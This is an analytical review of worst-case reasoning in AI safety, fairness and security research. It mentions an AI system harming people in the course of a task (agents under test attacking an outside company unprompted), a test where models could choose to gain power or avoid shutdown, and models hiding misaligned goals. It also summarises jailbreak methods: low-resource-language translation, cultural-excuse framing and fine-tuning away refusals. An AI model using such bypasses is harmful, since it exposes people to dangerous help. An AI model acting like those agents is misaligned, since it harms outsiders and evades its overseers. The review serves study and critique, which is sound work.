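Chai and Wang study whether a gap between groups stays the same under attack, and they argue that robustness and fairness can support each other here. Tran and colleagues reach a conclusion that sounds like the opposite, but they study what happens to robustness when a developer reduces the ordinary gap. Suppose an adversary can change the model's answer for at most 5% of the real positives in each group. A gap of 3 points can then grow to at most 13. The same robustness would keep a gap of 30 points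 from shrinking much, so it makes the existing treatment of groups more stable without making it fairer.

Robustness and fairness are more closely connected when the permitted changes concern group membership. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) applies robustness-proving methods to gender bias, for example in salary prediction. If replacing "he" with "she" in a description never changes a model's prediction, the model is robust to that change and treats the two descriptions equally. It may still be less accurate for women, for instance because it misjudges careers more common among them.

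### Language models

For language models, the best recent evidence comes from *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models with 43,961 English and Portuguese prompts that tried to elicit hateful text about 16 minority groups. Within a single model, the share of prompts resisted differed by up to 42% between groups. Larger models resisted more attacks on average but had wider gaps between groups.

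The worst-served group here is the people the text targets, who may never use the model. The study therefore doesn't show whether the models answer those groups' own questions less accurately, or whether safety training has improved or worsened that accuracy. Brito and colleagues go too far in attributing the differences solely to the target group. They used the same kinds of attack throughout, but built the prompts from a different set of hateful texts for each group, and some sets may have been easier for a model to recognise. The models they tested, such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini, are also well behind current ones.

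They then trained a small model (about a billion parameters) further on examples of better and worse responses, and it became more resistant to attacks involving groups and methods absent from the training. This suggests that a developer may not have to protect each group separately, though the result comes from only one model.

Ehghaghi and colleagues found that other safety training had uneven effects, increasing the resources needed to attack one model mainly for requests about expert advice and disinformation. Those are categories of harm, so the result provides even less evidence about how well the model serves different users.

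### Protection against the worst outcome

None of these experiments measured protection against the worst outcome. Resistance to hostile inputs can block a disaster that begins with such an input, but a faulty update can cause a disaster without one. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked an outside company without any hostile user telling them to, and OpenAI described the attack as an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the tests. Equal performance across groups doesn't rule out a disaster either, because an update that harmed every group at the same rate would still show equal performance.

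Limiting the largest accident can conflict with fairness. In the staged release, patients at the first tenth of the hospitals are exposed to any fault that has not yet been found. If those hospitals mostly treat group C, the developer has cut the largest accident from 50,000 patients to 5,000, but most of the remaining risk falls on the group the assistant already serves worst.

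## When does one worst case lead to another?

One worst case can cause another, even though fixing one often leaves the others unchanged or makes them worse. An adversary who finds a rewording that makes the hospital assistant give a dangerous answer has found a worst input. That input contributes to a worst outcome only if the answer reaches a patient, nobody at the hospital notices, and this happens on a large scale. Each step needs its own evidence, because the whole chain cannot be more likely than its least likely step.

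### From a worst input to a worst outcome

Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, whereas tests of jailbreaks usually assume that the adversary can only send messages to the model. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers therefore trained a version to be as capable of misuse as they could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) treats that version as the worst case. The researchers removed the model's refusals and tried to improve its performance in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

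They compared this version with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the misuse version beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. In tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In cybersecurity it never beat o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of existing open models but would not substantially advance them, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

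The study estimates a ceiling on what the model can do, and even that ceiling is uncertain. Like a successful attack, the misuse version shows that at least this much capability is within reach, but someone else might get more. Wallace and colleagues say that they may have missed the maximum because their training data were limited and their tools simple. They also didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, so the worst versions of those models may be more capable than their scores indicate.

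The step from capability to harm is longer. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for difficult parts of an attack, and a good score doesn't show that anyone would carry out the rest. For example, Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. That might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but on a live system so many attempts would risk discovery. The likely harm from the same capability therefore depends on where it is used. The trial with novices was meant to answer a separate question, whether a model's knowledge helps a person in a laboratory.

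Comparing a new model with existing ones can also hide a gradual rise in danger. If each of twenty releases raised the chance of a successful attack by only 5% over the one before, the chance would end up about 2.7 times as high. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend judging the absolute risk as well.

### From a badly served language to a worst input

Developers have mostly trained models to refuse harmful requests in English. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated such requests into "low-resource" languages, those with little text available for training. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the requests in English. It gave them to nearly half in a single low-resource language such as Zulu, but to less than 15% in any single language with more training data. For several low-resource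 languages combined, the rate was about 79%.

The combined figure is higher because an adversary can choose a different language for each request. If L is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, then

max over languages of [ avg over requests of L ] ≤ avg over requests of [ max over languages of L ]

The left side is the failure rate for the worst-served language. The right side is the worst-input rate for an adversary who can use any of the languages, and it can never be lower than the left. A weak safeguard in one language therefore sets a minimum for the worst-input rate, however good the English safeguard is. This holds only if both sides count the same failures. For example, a model that writes clumsy Zulu serves Zulu speakers badly, but that doesn't necessarily help an adversary.

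The gap has shrunk considerably since 2023, at least in the leading commercial models. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated an older multilingual test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. In the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, results for low-resource languages were within 1% of those for English. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) also found that translation alone was mostly ineffective against commercial models, though they warn that a bad translation can make safeguards look stronger than they are.

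In their main study, Lee and colleagues tested models on 1,235 harmful requests in English and Korean, and the models gave less harmful help in Korean. Part of this effect came from the jailbreak wording in the requests. Without that wording, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open-source models were less safe in Korean than in English. Korean also has far more training text than Zulu, so the result is only weak evidence about the languages that caused the original concern.

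Some models still give unsafe answers in those languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English, but it gave 35 to the 375 translations of those requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, a rate of 9.3%. If its true rate in English were 4%, it would still give no unsafe answers to 75 requests about 5% of the time, so the gap could be smaller than it looks. The test also can't separate weak safeguards from translation errors or mistakes by the program that judged the answers.

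*LSR* (2026), which tests models in West African languages, reports a much larger gap. A model that refuses about 90% of harmful requests in English may refuse only 35–55% in these languages. (The paper elsewhere gives 35–55% as the rate at which safeguards fail, but by its own figures that is the rate at which they hold.) Adding a cultural excuse, such as research for a historical novel, worked better at getting harmful requests past the safeguards in Igbo and Igala than in English.

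The weakness can harm two groups of people. The first is the language's speakers, who may get dangerous answers without trying to. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Deng and colleagues in which low-resource languages were about three times as likely as high-resource ones to draw harmful content from a model, even when the user had no bad intent. *LSR* notes that health, legal and government services in countries such as Nigeria and Ghana are adopting these models. The second group is the victims of someone who uses the language to get around the safeguards. That person may live anywhere and need only a translation program.

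Protecting one set doesn't necessarily protect the other. If the hospital assistant refused every message in Yoruba, adversaries could no longer exploit that language, but the refusals would also shut out Yoruba-speaking patients. Training it to answer safely in Yoruba would help those patients, but would hardly change the worst-input rate if adversaries already had an equally effective jailbreak in English.

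### From a rare failure to a near certainty

A rare failure can become almost certain without an adversary if enough people use the system. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one ordinary query in 10 million. The chance that it passes 10,000 test queries is

(1 − 0.0000001)^10,000 ≈ 99.9%

In a billion queries, the developer should expect about 100 dangerous answers. The calculation is the same as for an adversary who keeps repeating a request, except that the attempts come from ordinary users.

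Passing 10,000 tests is weak evidence that a system used on this scale is safe. With 95% confidence, it rules out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000, and a rate just below that would produce almost 300,000 dangerous answers in a billion queries. Ruling out failure rates above 1 in 10 million at the same confidence would require about 30 million tests without a failure.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get more information from a small test by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it would produce a bad answer if asked again. An ordinary test records only whether each query produced one. For a particular answer, they don't need to ask thousands of times, because they can multiply the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of that answer.

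As the number of queries grows, the highest elicitation probability among them tends to rise. Jones and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of this probability often shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. If the factor were two, for example, each tenfold increase would halve the negative logarithm.

| Number of queries | Negative natural logarithm | Highest elicitation probability |
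|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 8.9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

A developer with 1,000 test queries could measure the first two rows and forecast the others. None of the test queries would look alarming, but the developer would forecast that 100,000 queries probably include one that produces the bad answer more than an eighth of the time. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test, so a few unusual queries can distort the forecast.

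They tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this measure, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were much less accurate. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries.

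The highest probability isn't the whole risk. If each of a billion queries had the same 1 in 10 million chance of failure, the highest probability would still be 1 in 10 million, but at least one failure would be almost certain. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the chance of at least one failure among n queries,

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities. With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

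In one experiment without an adversary, researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to gain power or avoid being switched off. They used a small test to forecast how likely the model was to choose that option under the worst instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points for questions on which no instructions in the small test had pushed the probability above 50%, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

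These results cover increases of up to 1,000 times in the number of queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase, and Jones and colleagues note that deployed models process billions of queries a day. Their test and deployment queries also came from the same source. The trend from the test may not hold if real users ask about things the testers never thought of, or if an adversary learns from refusals.

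*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) addresses the narrower problem of how often a model will produce one particular piece of text when its inputs are generated at random by an exactly specified procedure. Wu and Hilton ran each of three very small models about 4.3 billion times to establish the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Their estimation methods could use only about 65,000 runs.

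One family of methods, importance sampling, picks inputs that are likely to trigger the output and then corrects for oversampling them. Suppose these inputs are 100,000 times as common in the altered sample as in the original one, and 12 of 100 sampled inputs trigger the output. The estimate is then 12/100 divided by 100,000, or 1.2 in a million. The other family fits a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers and extrapolates, so it doesn't need any triggering inputs. Importance sampling did better in the experiments, but it fails if nobody can find a triggering input.

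Wu and Hilton try to estimate a probability for a precisely defined set of inputs, while Jones and colleagues follow a trend in more realistic but less precisely defined queries. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports problems with both types of method that Wu and Hilton tried. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no input that triggers them and returns an estimate of zero. The extrapolation method tends to overestimate because it treats parts of the model's internal numbers as independent when they are only uncorrelated. The paper proposes a new way to score estimates and a method that reaches a rare event in stages. For example, six successive stages with a 1 in 10 chance each would give a probability of 1 in a million.

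None of this turns a failure into a catastrophe by itself. A hundred dangerous answers may be terrible for the hundred patients who receive them, but the harm is far smaller than the harm to the 50,000 patients in the faulty update. Volume leads to a worst outcome only if a single failure could be catastrophic, or if something makes many failures happen together before anyone can respond.

### From many smaller harms to a collapse

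*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI might destroy humanity or its prospects. Under the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by an AI system much more intelligent than people. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many less severe disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The trigger need not be large, because the earlier damage has left society unable to absorb it.

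Kasirzadeh illustrates the second hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. AI systems have spread propaganda, made household devices easy to attack, extended surveillance and eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The harms are unequal. Some people face discriminatory profiling, and very few people hold most of the wealth. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets collapse, distrust hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

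The argument depends on how quickly society recovers, as an invented model shows. Suppose society starts with a resilience score of 100 and collapses if the score drops below 50. Each year, AI-related harms remove 8 points, and society regains 20% of its shortfall from 100. The score then falls towards 60 and stays there. A shock of 30 points, which society would have survived at the start, would now cause a collapse. If the annual harms stay the same but society regains only 10% of the shortfall each year, the score drops below 50 in the tenth year without any shock.

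Nobody has measured that rate. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls gradual scenarios, including Kasirzadeh's, "insufficiently sociologically specified". He objects that they include only feedback that makes the risks worse and show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. People might organise against AI, governments might restrict it, and some countries might adopt it much more slowly than others.

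The criticism is a little too strong, since Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path includes partial recoveries, and she mentions that citizens resist surveillance. But in her account their resistance leads to more surveillance, and she doesn't explain why it would fail. She leaves the critical thresholds to other research and says models of the feedback still have to be built and tested against historical data. Adding opposition wouldn't necessarily make the future safer. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause major social conflict, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a healthy bank.

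The last link, from collapse to permanent loss, is weaker still. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread and economic effects of COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains why a crisis might spread everywhere but not why nobody could rebuild afterwards, and connections can also bring outside help.

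*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this distinction. If a global catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening and humanity would recover from it 90% of the time, the existential risk from that catastrophe is 0.1%. The paper then adds the risk of permanent loss without any such catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, concerns a loss of that kind, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government. To count this as an existential risk, someone still has to show that people couldn't regain their influence.

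Gradual harm is also difficult to test for. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), it can develop through repeated use without any single event clearly breaking a rule. That is a good reason to keep records over time, but the paper's argument for large effects from AI relies on an analogy with social media. Kasirzadeh also calls for monitoring and simulation, which would provide evidence the accumulative hypothesis currently lacks.

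### Measured and argued links

The most direct evidence is for the link from a badly served language to a worst input, because researchers can send the same requests in several languages and count the harmful answers. The link from a rare failure to a nearly certain one is simple arithmetic once the failure rate is known, but that rate usually comes from a forecast. Researchers have measured only some of the early steps in the two chains that end in a worst outcome.

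| Chain | Measured | Argued |
|---|---|---|
| Worst input to worst outcome | Test scores of a model retrained for misuse | That someone would use it successfully and cause harm on a large scale |
| Badly served language to worst input | Harmful answers to translated test requests | How often speakers receive such answers in daily use, and how often attackers take this route |
| Rare failure to near certainty | Growth in risk over up to three powers of ten | That the same trend continues to billions of real queries |
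| Many smaller harms to a collapse | Some of the individual harms | That they reinforce one another, overcome opposition and prevent recovery |

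## Where have the three meanings been confused?

One worst case sometimes leads to another, so a writer can switch between them without noticing. This is made easier by words like "robust", which means little until someone specifies what has to stay stable, which changes it has to withstand and how much variation is acceptable. One engineer might call the medication assistant robust because hostile rewordings rarely produce dangerous answers. Another might call it robust because it stays accurate when a hospital with different patients starts using it, and either claim could be true while the other is false.

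The term "AI security" is ambiguous too. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda drawn up with the help of more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, notes that it can mean protecting AI systems from cyberattacks or the effects of AI on national security. "Alignment" can mean that a system follows one user's wishes or that it respects the values of society. The experts ranked a standard set of terms ninth for cost-effectiveness, but it did not make the top ten for importance. The cost-effectiveness score rises with importance and falls with the effort required and the amount others are already doing, so the experts seem to regard clearer language as an easy improvement that few people are working on, not as an urgent one. The suggested projects include searching laws such as the EU AI Act for ambiguous terms.

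Using a term in two senses causes problems when someone uses evidence about one sense to draw a conclusion about another. It does no harm as long as everyone knows which sense is meant.

### Evidence borrowed from another sense

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that mainstream researchers try to improve average performance, whereas safety researchers must ensure that catastrophic failures never occur. One sentence lists five things that alignment research needs, starting with "worst-case (tail) safety" and including adversarial stress-testing. The citations for the whole list appear together at the end and include both Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence and the paper by Mądry and colleagues on adversarial training.

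The adversarial-training paper is out of place as support for the first item. It describes a method for classifying small images, not for preventing a catastrophe. Its formula averages over images and has no term for how much harm an error does. Navaie's own criteria would count this against it, because they rate a study that reports only average performance under attack as weak on worst-case risk. However, the paper is a reasonable choice as support for stress-testing, and Navaie cites it for that purpose elsewhere, so the citation is ambiguous and not clearly wrong.

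Navaie raises the possibility that advanced systems will deceive their developers by hiding misaligned goals during tests. The evidence cited includes research on deceptive models, but also a 2015 paper on adversarial examples, which is harder to defend. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered to make a model err, so a person is attacking the model, whereas a deceptive model would be attacking its developers. The fact that people can fool models is no evidence that models will try to fool people. The citation would be fair if Navaie meant only that adversarial examples and deceptive models both produce failures that ordinary tests miss.

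The same ambiguity affects a pilot survey in the paper. Navaie checked ten alignment papers for several features, including "worst-case or adversarial reporting". The four papers that had it were all about adversarial testing. Three covered safety evaluation or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and one covered robustness. None of the six papers on RLHF or on models' internal workings had it.

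A paper that reports an attack success rate passes this check even if it never mentions a catastrophe, so the 40% figure can't show how many of the papers considered worst outcomes. With only ten papers and one coder, the margin of error would be wide anyway (17% to 69%, by Navaie's calculation). Recording the two features separately would solve the first problem with little extra work.

### Hard to check and dangerous to get wrong

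Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims to prove that nobody can guarantee the safety of highly capable AI systems. Part of the argument uses a further sense of "worst case" from the theory of computation, where it means the hardest problem of a given size that a program might have to solve. Quicksort, a common sorting method, needs about 20 million steps for a typical list of a million items but about a trillion if the items are in the least favourable order. Programmers use it anyway because that order is rare.

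A policy is a rule that assigns an output to every input. Yao proves that checking that a policy never does harm is "coNP-complete" by turning a logical formula into a policy that is safe only if the formula is true however its variables are set. A formula with 50 yes-or-no variables has about 10^15 settings. One setting that makes the formula false is enough to refute it, but nobody knows a method that quickly confirms every formula that is always true, and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

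Therefore, no known method can quickly verify every safe policy, but the policy a particular developer has built may still be easy to verify. The formula "A or not A", for example, is plainly true, however many other variables are joined to it with "or". Researchers can also certify some image classifiers against small changes to their inputs, even though the general problem is hard in the same sense.

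Yao expects this objection and replies, among other things, that a single failure could be existential. That possibility is a reason to want a proof of safety, but it does not make any given system harder to check, just as a bridge does not become harder to inspect when more people cross it.

A better reply is that a capable system with the wrong goals would search for the rare situations in which it could do harm, instead of meeting them by chance. The earlier example of a review that catches 99 of 100 harmful plans relies on this reasoning, which does connect worst inputs with worst outcomes. A system might even arrange its own workings to resist inspection and so become one of the difficult cases. Yao constructs a policy of this type, whose harmful behaviour depends on a secret cryptographic key, but building one on purpose does not show that training would produce one. The theorem gives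 no reason to expect a misaligned system that seeks out its overseers' blind spots, so the step from hard verification to existential danger is defensible only for someone who already expects one.

A simpler flaw is treating every error as a catastrophe. Yao defines a policy's alignment error as the share of inputs on which it does any harm, and reserves the word "catastrophe" for harm above a critical level. Yet in a later calculation, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second with an error rate of one in a billion is said to fail catastrophically about every 11.6 days, which is the interval between harmful outputs of any severity. If one harmful output in 10,000 were catastrophic, the interval between catastrophes would be about 317 years.

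Yao also says that verification stays intractable when society tolerates a few errors, as long as the tolerance is below a threshold. According to the paper, this threshold shrinks exponentially as m, a measure of the system's complexity, increases. If it were exactly 2^−m, it would be about one in a billion when m is 30 and about one in 10^30 when m is 100. A tolerance of one in a billion, which Yao expects society to demand, is then far above the threshold for a complex system, so the result does not apply, although Yao concludes that it does.

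In principle, a developer could check for an error rate of one in a billion by running about three billion tests, but that would not protect against someone who can find and choose the failing inputs. The system's safety then depends on whether an attacker, or the system itself, is looking for those inputs, which a theorem about how long verification takes cannot show.

### Objections that miss their target

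"The worst case is unlikely" is a sensible reply about the faulty update, but not about an adversary. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference with a checksum, a short number that a sender calculates from a message so that the recipient can detect accidental damage. A typical 16-bit checksum misses random damage about once in 65,536 cases. An attacker who changes the message can calculate a new checksum to match, so the recipient never detects the change.

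The reply also fails for group C, whose members now get wrong answers to 12% of their questions. Only 5% of queries come from this group, but that doesn't make a wrong answer any less likely for a patient in it.

Published examples of this mistake are harder to find. Yao defends worst-case analysis against the view that good average performance is enough, but attributes that view to a hypothetical "critical reader". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) comes closer to an example by summarising two complaints that divide AI safety and AI ethics researchers.

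According to the distraction argument, focusing on improbable existential risks takes money, talent and attention away from harms that marginalised communities already suffer. When the argument is used to criticise research on worst outcomes, it uses the right sense of "worst case". But Roytburg and Miller also count robustness and adversarial testing as safety research, and the objection that the risks are improbable is much weaker there, because attacks on current models often succeed. A critic who dismissed all safety research as speculative would dismiss that work too.

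The opposite complaint, which they call the scoping argument, is that ethics researchers ask for things like "justice" that engineers cannot turn into code. That may be a fair criticism of a proposal to reform an institution, but not of a worst-group error rate, which is as precise as an attack success rate.

Neither Yao nor Roytburg and Miller document an exchange in which a named critic answers a claim about one sense of "worst case" with an argument about another, so this type of confusion is hard to prove.

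### What "safety" and "security" cover

Changing the wording can also change what an organisation protects. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) takes its definitions from engineering, where safety means preventing a system from harming the people and things around it, and security means preventing hostile people or conditions from harming the system. Alignment is neither, because it only requires the system to do what people intend, and what they intend may cause harm.

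In Khlaaf's example, the designers of a self-driving car intend it to get into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it to cross into a lane if that would make other drivers brake, accelerate or corner harder than 2 metres per second squared. A car that always reached its lane by forcing others to brake hard would meet the designers' intention and still be unsafe.

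Khlaaf also objects to how AI researchers have borrowed the term "red teaming". In cybersecurity, it means staging an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds, but in AI it has come to mean searching for prompts that make a language model produce harmful text. A company can do a lot of this prompt testing without learning whether it would notice a real attack, but a customer who knows only the older meaning may assume the company has tested that. She warns that borrowed terms can create a false sense of assurance in this way.

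For Lin and colleagues, by contrast, safety is about unintended harm and security is about deliberate attacks. If someone persuades a model to help design a weapon, Khlaaf would presumably call it a safety problem because the harm passes from the system to the outside world. Lin and colleagues would be more likely to call it a security problem because the person acts deliberately.

Both accounts, however, class bias as a safety problem. Khlaaf includes biased output among the hazards that a safety assessment should cover. Lin and colleagues describe a medical system that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because of its biases. By either definition, an organisation whose remit changes from safety to security is no longer responsible for the worst-served group.

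### The UK institute's new name

In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government announced that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". In a letter published by UK Parliament (2025), Kyle explained that the new name reflected the institute's work on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. "Security" here refers mainly to the security of the country and its citizens, not of the AI system, so a model that no hacker can break into might still be a security risk if it helps someone commit fraud.

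Defenders said little had changed. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, Kyle said the name matched priorities the team had always had, and that its work did not centre on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination. He added that his department dealt with these issues elsewhere, for example through a "fairness innovation challenge" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said its focus "from the start has been on security" (LBC, *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*).

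Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, disagreed. He objected in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the government had explicitly removed bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. He also told Fortune (2025) that the government had previously committed to tackling such harms through the institute. The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, instead criticised the AI Security Institute's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory, and warned that the cyber vulnerabilities of frontier models could themselves threaten national security.

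Birtwistle has the better case on the history. When the government launched the institute in November 2023, it said the institute would explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Hogarth may still be right about how the staff spent their time. If they worked on a narrower range of risks than the government announced, the new name changed the government's promise more than it changed their work.

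The two sides may also have meant different things by "bias". The government paired it with freedom of speech, which suggests a concern with political slant in a model's answers, while Birtwistle was talking about discrimination. Testing whether a medical assistant gives more wrong answers to group C has little to do with free speech. But Kyle's statement mentioned discrimination as well as bias, so it is hard to read the statement as excluding only political slant.

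The announcement made clear that the institute would not test for unequal service, so the renaming did not itself confuse the senses. It could still confuse people later, especially because the institute kept the initials AISI. Someone who hears that AISI has tested a model might assume the tests covered every harm people associate with safety.

Whether the worst-served groups have lost protection depends on what the rest of the department does. Even if another programme exists, its staff may not have similar resources or the same access to unreleased models. The institute cannot ignore differences between groups altogether, because weak safeguards in one language are also a security problem.

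### Two communities that seldom write together

Researchers in communities that rarely work together may misunderstand each other. Roytburg and Miller measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are, starting with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 relevant papers. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

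They then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had co-written one. Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations are between authors from the same community.

That figure seems to leave out a large part of the network. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' links are with other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' links are with other ethics authors. For every 100 links between two safety authors, these percentages imply about 36 links between safety and ethics authors and 77 between two ethics authors. The share of links within a community is then 177 out of 213, or 83%, but only if no other authors are counted. This calculation excludes the links of authors who have published on both subjects, who make up 51% of the network.

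The 83.1% figure therefore applies only to authors who have published in just one of the two fields. These authors do form separate groups, since only about half of their links would be within a community if the two labels were distributed at random. But half of the fields' regular authors have published in both, so the fields are hard to describe as isolated from each other. Some of these mixed authors may have only a slight connection with one field, since a single matching keyword puts an author in the mixed category.

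Other measurements show smaller differences from chance. The last column gives the result after the researchers shuffled the community labels at random.

| Measure | Actual network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest safety–ethics paths that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |

Roytburg and Miller take the 58% as a sign that contact between the fields depends on a few people, in this case about 46. It does, but this is nearly as true in the shuffled network, because well-connected authors are on many paths in any network. They also report that the figure falls to zero when they remove the 100 best-connected authors, and call the connection extremely fragile, but the figure also falls to zero in both of their random comparisons.

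The study acknowledges that it left out journals and preprints, and that joint authorship measures collaboration, not influence. Two researchers can read each other's work for years without writing a paper together. The study also classifies both research on worst inputs and research on worst outcomes as safety, so it cannot detect confusion between the two, which is the mistake Navaie and Yao make.

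### Misunderstanding or disagreement?

The communities may understand each other well but disagree about values, evidence and money. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers seem more social and institutional than intellectual, but they also trace the separation to tensions over risk, evidence and moral priorities. Co-authorship records are compatible with both explanations, and also with misunderstanding.

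Philosophers test whether a dispute is only about words by banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Navaie uses adversarial examples to support the claim that models might deceive their developers. Without the word "adversarial", the evidence is that people can trick models into misreading pictures, so the apparent support came largely from the shared word. The difference between Khlaaf and Lin and colleagues over where to put weapons advice also looks mostly verbal, provided both would want someone to test for it.

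The dispute over the UK institute remains even without the words "safety", "security" and "bias". The government's position is then that this team will study weapons, hacking and crime but not discrimination. Birtwistle could accept that description and still think the decision is a bad one.

Better definitions would also clarify, but not settle, the argument over whether catastrophic risks distract from present harms. In an invented example, one grant would reduce the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people by one in a million, which saves 1,000 lives on average. Another would almost certainly save 600 patients from a group that hospitals have served badly for years. Two funders who agree on what every term means could still choose differently. One may doubt the one-in-a-million estimate, because if it is ten times too high, the first grant saves only 100 lives on average. The other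 may trust the estimate but believe that people who have already suffered an injustice should come first. They may also disagree about which project would find money elsewhere.

Some disagreements are about more than priorities. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) criticises benchmarks that treat a model as an isolated predictor, and argues that evaluators should study models together with the people and institutions that use them. Someone who holds this view can know how to calculate a worst-group error rate and still deny that it captures how a system treats a group.

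The handful of cases found so far suggests that the clearest confusions occur within individual papers, while the public disputes are mostly about substance. A survey could test this by asking researchers from each community what the sentence "the assistant's worst-case error rate is 12%" rules out. Terminology would be part of the problem if their answers differed by community, but not if the answers matched and the researchers still disagreed about what to fund. Gekker and colleagues recommend surveys of how researchers use key terms, along with tests of whether new definitions improve understanding. They also advise anyone who standardises the vocabulary to record genuine differences in assumptions or goals rather than try to remove them by definition.

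## What must be shown before a system is called robust or safe?

If the seller calls the medication assistant "robust and safe", a hospital deciding whether to buy it needs to know what evidence supports each word, even though researchers haven't agreed on their terms. Several laws now require developers to show something about worst inputs, worst-served groups or worst outcomes, but their requirements differ widely, and none sets a minimum level of performance.

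### Errors and attacks in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on developers of "high-risk" systems. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a system is high-risk if it is part of a product that certain EU safety laws already cover, or if its purpose is on a list that includes education and the administration of justice. In mid-2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The later date would probably apply to the assistant, because regulators usually treat software that guides medical treatment as a medical device.

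Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Its fourth paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in or around the system, and suggests remedies such as backups. The fifth covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how a system behaves, including by tampering with its training data or feeding it adversarial examples. A faulty update falls under the fourth paragraph and a hostile rewording under the fifth, so evidence about one doesn't satisfy the requirement for the other. It is less clear whether a patient with a valid account who tries to trick the assistant is an unauthorised third party.

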